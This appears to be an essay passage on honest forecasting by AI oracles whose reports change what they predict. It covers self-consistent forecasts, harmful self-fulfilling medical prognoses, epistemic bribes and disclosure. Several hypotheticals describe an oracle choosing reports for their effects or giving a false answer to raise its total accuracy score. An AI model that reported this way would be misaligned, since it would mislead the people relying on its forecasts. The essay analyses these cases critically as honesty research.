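Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it equals what the forecaster believes once the report is out. An honest report is therefore a self-consistent one, and both 10% and 90% qualify. Their reason for this standard is that people can plan around a number that remains accurate once reported, but can't conclude anything from one that might be far from the probability after it is reported. The standard assumes that an AI system has definite beliefs to compare with its reports. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that people might want more, ideally an oracle that doesn't think about influencing the world at all, or at least one that chooses good self-consistent answers over bad ones.

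Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The data, the prior and the kind of model determine the Predictor's answers, without any preference about the answers' effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power, or a bad prior.

Another everyday standard forbids misleading people even with true statements. An estate agent misleads a buyer by saying that no tenant has ever complained of damp if the house has never had a tenant. Similarly, a founder who hears only "10%" will probably conclude that her company was failing anyway, when its chance without a forecast was 40%.

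| Report | Equals the oracle's belief once made | Not chosen for its effects | Gives the reader a true picture of what could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 0.1, from an oracle that prefers failure | Yes | No | No |
| Startup: 0.1, the first answer that a fixed search found | Yes | Yes | No |
| Launch: 0.5, labelled as the chance if nobody reads it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launch: 0.65, for a better score | No | No | No |

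The labelled 0.5 is a true statement, so it seems odd to call it dishonest. It fails Oesterheld and colleagues' test only because they designed the test for plain forecasts, which people read as claims about what will happen.

Bengio and colleagues apply their definition to the Predictor, not to the number that the Scaffold releases. If the Scaffold picks 0.1 over 0.9 because releasing 0.1 would lead to fewer injuries, the Predictor has been honest, but the founder still receives a number chosen for its effects. Auditors can inspect the rule behind that choice, though the founder won't know there was a choice unless somebody tells her.

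### A correct prognosis that does harm

An accurate forecast can also hurt the person it is about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who will live longest. Researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

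Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model forecasts 70% and 40%. If doctors now treat only patients with a forecast above 50%, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%.

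The usual check would make the model look better than before. Hospitals often judge such models by discrimination, meaning how well they rank patients. The standard measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because withholding the treatment widens the gap between the two groups.

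Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall after the hospital starts using it, and harmful if some group then does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both in a setting where it uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treated everyone and now treats only patients with a good forecast, the model is harmful and self-fulfilling whenever the treatment helps the group that loses it and doesn't hurt the other group. In their simulations, this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

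A good model can look worse for the same reason. If doctors give preventive medicine to patients the model predicts are at high risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, and their outcomes become harder to distinguish from everyone else's. A hospital that judged models by AUC alone might keep the radiotherapy model and drop this one.

The forecast of 40% for fast-growing tumours isn't self-consistent, since only 20% of these patients survive once doctors act on it. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the model forecasts 20%, doctors still withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive. This is the only self-consistent answer, because any forecast up to 50% leads to a 20% chance of survival and any higher one leads to 40%. An oracle could give this answer without acting strategically. If it falsely reported 51%, the patient would get the treatment and have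 twice the chance of surviving.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest limiting an oracle that gives self-consistent answers to cases where there is only one such answer and it is desirable. The radiotherapy case has only one, but nobody should want it. The problem is how the hospital uses the forecast, which covers how long a patient is likely to live, not whether radiotherapy would help. A forecast of "40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it" shows whether radiotherapy would help, and the oracle doesn't have to lie to get the patient treated.

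A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a 40% survival forecast survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then for each group, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the change in treatment makes no difference. Similarly, if a single report p equals both the baseline and f(p), the report has not changed the chance. Self-consistent answers can still be useful. The launch forecast of 0.6 is correct only after people have heard it, and it raises the chance of success by ten points.

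Harm of this kind can be hard to discover afterwards. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance of survival is at least 10% according to a model, and the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant recipients. They stop getting ECMO, and their survival may get worse. If the machines later improve enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

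*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change what happens, from "operative" ones, which change only how it happens. A hopeless forecast would be operative if, for example, it led doctors to switch off the ventilator of a patient who would have died the next day anyway. The forecast does less harm in this case, but the patient's death still can't show whether it was right.

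*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast. This would help a system learn what treatment can do. This approach works less well as more doctors follow the forecasts, because fewer patients with poor forecasts are then treated.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

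Philosophers have a similar dispute about beliefs. According to accuracy-first epistemology, a belief is good fundamentally because it is close to the truth. But if holding a belief changes the facts, a person could choose beliefs for the accuracy they would bring about. The philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of such cases in 2013, and Konek and Levinstein reply to her in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

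In one case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief, x, that he will succeed. Every degree of belief therefore matches the chance it produces. But his expected inaccuracy, measured by the Brier penalty, is x(1 − x), which is zero only if he is certain of success or certain of failure. Greaves says that one feels pulled both ways, because any degree of belief seems right given the chance, but only an extreme one is guaranteed to match what happens perfectly.

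In another case, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she doubts she will get the promotion. If her degree of belief that she will get it is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x, so the two match only at 0.5.

In Greaves's hardest case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x. If Emily is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her lowest expected total Brier penalty is 2.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child, all ten are certain to come out. She is then wrong about one child and right about ten, for a total penalty of 1.

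Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe" and argues that any plausible accuracy-first theory would imply that Emily should take it. An oracle could have the same incentive if its developers scored it on the total accuracy of many forecasts, because one obviously false answer might make ten other events easier to predict.

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves conflates two things people can evaluate, the act of adopting a belief and the state of having it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he has picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket. But if the detective has written "butter" when the basket contains margarine, she should change her notes. Beliefs are good if they match the world, whereas actions are good if they make the world match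 what people want.

On this view, a person is irrational if, given her evidence, she should expect some other beliefs to be more accurate than her own. Her evidence includes what she knows about her current beliefs and their effects, but the effects that a different belief would have had don't count. Emily fails this test if she takes the bribe, because she knows a child is in front of her. Adopting the false belief may still be the best *act* for someone who cares only about total accuracy, just as building a particle collider may be. Konek and Levinstein regard this as a practical judgement that has no bearing on what is rational to believe.

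| Case | Best act for someone who cares only about accuracy | Beliefs that pass Konek and Levinstein's test |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice's promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emily and the child in front of her | 0 | 1 |

The test for beliefs has the same structure as performative stability, and the test for acts corresponds to the score-maximising report. Konek and Levinstein therefore give a philosophical argument for preferring self-consistent answers to high-scoring ones.

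But their test can't be used to choose between self-consistent answers. Suppose Bob believes whatever an oracle tells him about the leap. Every report from 0 to 1 would pass, including a report of 0 that makes him fall. The test also doesn't show how to reach a good answer. At 0.2, Alice should prefer 0.8, and at 0.8 she should prefer 0.2, which is the same endless alternation that repeated asking can produce. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality only determines which beliefs to avoid, not what to do.

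### When no belief fits

Konek and Levinstein also consider a boss who is certain to promote Alice if her degree of belief that she'll be promoted is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. No degree of belief passes their test, just as no single forecast was correct for the flood barrier. They conclude that Alice is irrational whatever she believes. They say the fault is in her situation, and that a theory of rationality doesn't have to guarantee that every situation allows a rational belief.

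In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie argued for a more radical conclusion, that someone in a self-referential case can be rational even if her probabilities violate the laws of probability. Take a statement that is true exactly if Alice's degree of belief in it is below 0.5. If she gives 0.5 to the statement and 0.5 to its negation, the statement is false, and her Brier penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. No pair of numbers that adds up to 1 gives a lower penalty. But if she gives 0.5 to the statement and 1 to its negation, the statement is still false, and her penalty is only 0.25.

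An oracle that reported the two probabilities separately could gain in the same way, by announcing a 50% chance that an event happens and a 100% chance that it doesn't. Developers could prevent this by asking for one probability and subtracting it from 1 to get the other, but that wouldn't make either number correct.

Konek and Levinstein apply the same reply to Caie's cases. If Alice is certain that the negation is true, she should expect a degree of belief of 0 in the statement to be more accurate than 0.5, so her incoherent beliefs fail the test too. This also seems right for reports, because a reader who hears "50% yes and 100% no" learns less than one who hears that no single forecast would stay true.

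Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement when her own degree of belief is evidence about the statement in this way. For an oracle, this would presumably mean declining to give a number. Declining avoids a false answer, but in the flood example the barrier stays open and the city floods. The oracle would have to explain why it has no number to give.

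Other philosophers allow the effects of a belief or statement to count in its favour. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends such a norm and relates it to Barnett's 2023 proposal that people may assert whatever would be likely enough to be true if they asserted it. This is close to Oesterheld and colleagues' standard. If investors treat "the startup will succeed" like a 90% forecast of success, and "the startup will fail" like a 10% forecast of success, each statement would be 90% likely to be true once made, so a speaker could assert either one, but not both.

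A report is something an oracle gives to people, so it is more like an act than a belief. Konek and Levinstein's argument therefore supports requiring the oracle's estimates to fit the world, but doesn't settle which estimate to release. That is a practical question, so it is reasonable to consider what effects the release would have. LawZero's separation of the Predictor from the Scaffold fits this division between making estimates and releasing them. Even if the Predictor is honest, then, releasing 0.1 may still have been unfair to the founder.

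### Telling the reader everything

The oracle could tell the founder and her investors everything it has worked out: the chance if nobody hears a forecast (40%), how that chance would change with each possible report, and the three reports that would come true (10%, 80% and 90%). Nobody who understood this would conclude that the company was bound to fail.

All of these describe what would happen in a specified situation, so people's reaction to the message can't make them false. "If investors heard only a forecast of 90%, the chance would be 90%" remains true when investors hear something else. But if the situation never arises, no outcome would expose a lie about it, as with the forecasts for the intensive care unit.

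Even a completely accurate message leaves out the chance of success once people have read it. The reaction function gives the response to a single number, not to a page of explanation. Suppose the investors in the launch example receive the full account, including the fact that 60% would stay true if announced alone, and the explanation halves their response to that figure. The chance of success is then 55%, so an investor who takes 60% as the current chance overestimates it by five percentage points, even though everything in the message is true.

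The oracle could add a final line giving the chance once people have read the whole message, but that number has to be self-consistent too. If investors respond to that number at half strength, it should be about 54%. To find it, the oracle needs to know how people react to long explanations, and there are probably even fewer records of that than of reactions to unusual forecasts. More than one number may also be self-consistent. If the startup's investors skip the explanation and read only the last number, 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent again.

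Publishing the reaction function can also change it. Investors who learn that a report of 80% leads to only a 65% chance of success may discount the next such report. The oracle estimated the function for people who hadn't seen it, so it would have to estimate it again.

A full account could be dangerous in the case of a bank run. Depositors who would have stayed calm after a forecast of 10% might withdraw their money on learning that a forecast of 90% would also come true. If the full account raised the chance of a run to 30%, the short forecast would be safer, though less informative. The full account would also show anyone who wanted to ruin the bank which forecast to announce. A guardrail should therefore check a full account like any other release.

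Fuller disclosure therefore has effects of its own, but it still seems more honest than a single self-consistent number. Investors who hear only "10%" may leave because they think the company is weak. Investors who read the full account learn that the outcome depends largely on what they do, which gives them a more accurate reason for staying or leaving. A set-valued answer such as [0.10, 0.90] conveys some of this, but not that the range is wide because of the investors' own reaction.

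Adding a short explanation to the forecast may provide much of the benefit. The oracle could tell the founder that its forecast is 10%, that the chance would be 40% if nobody heard a forecast, and that a forecast of 90% would also have been accurate. Her investors might react differently to this longer answer, so the oracle would have to recalculate the 10%. The radiotherapy patient's doctor needs only the two survival rates, which remain correct whichever treatment the doctor chooses.
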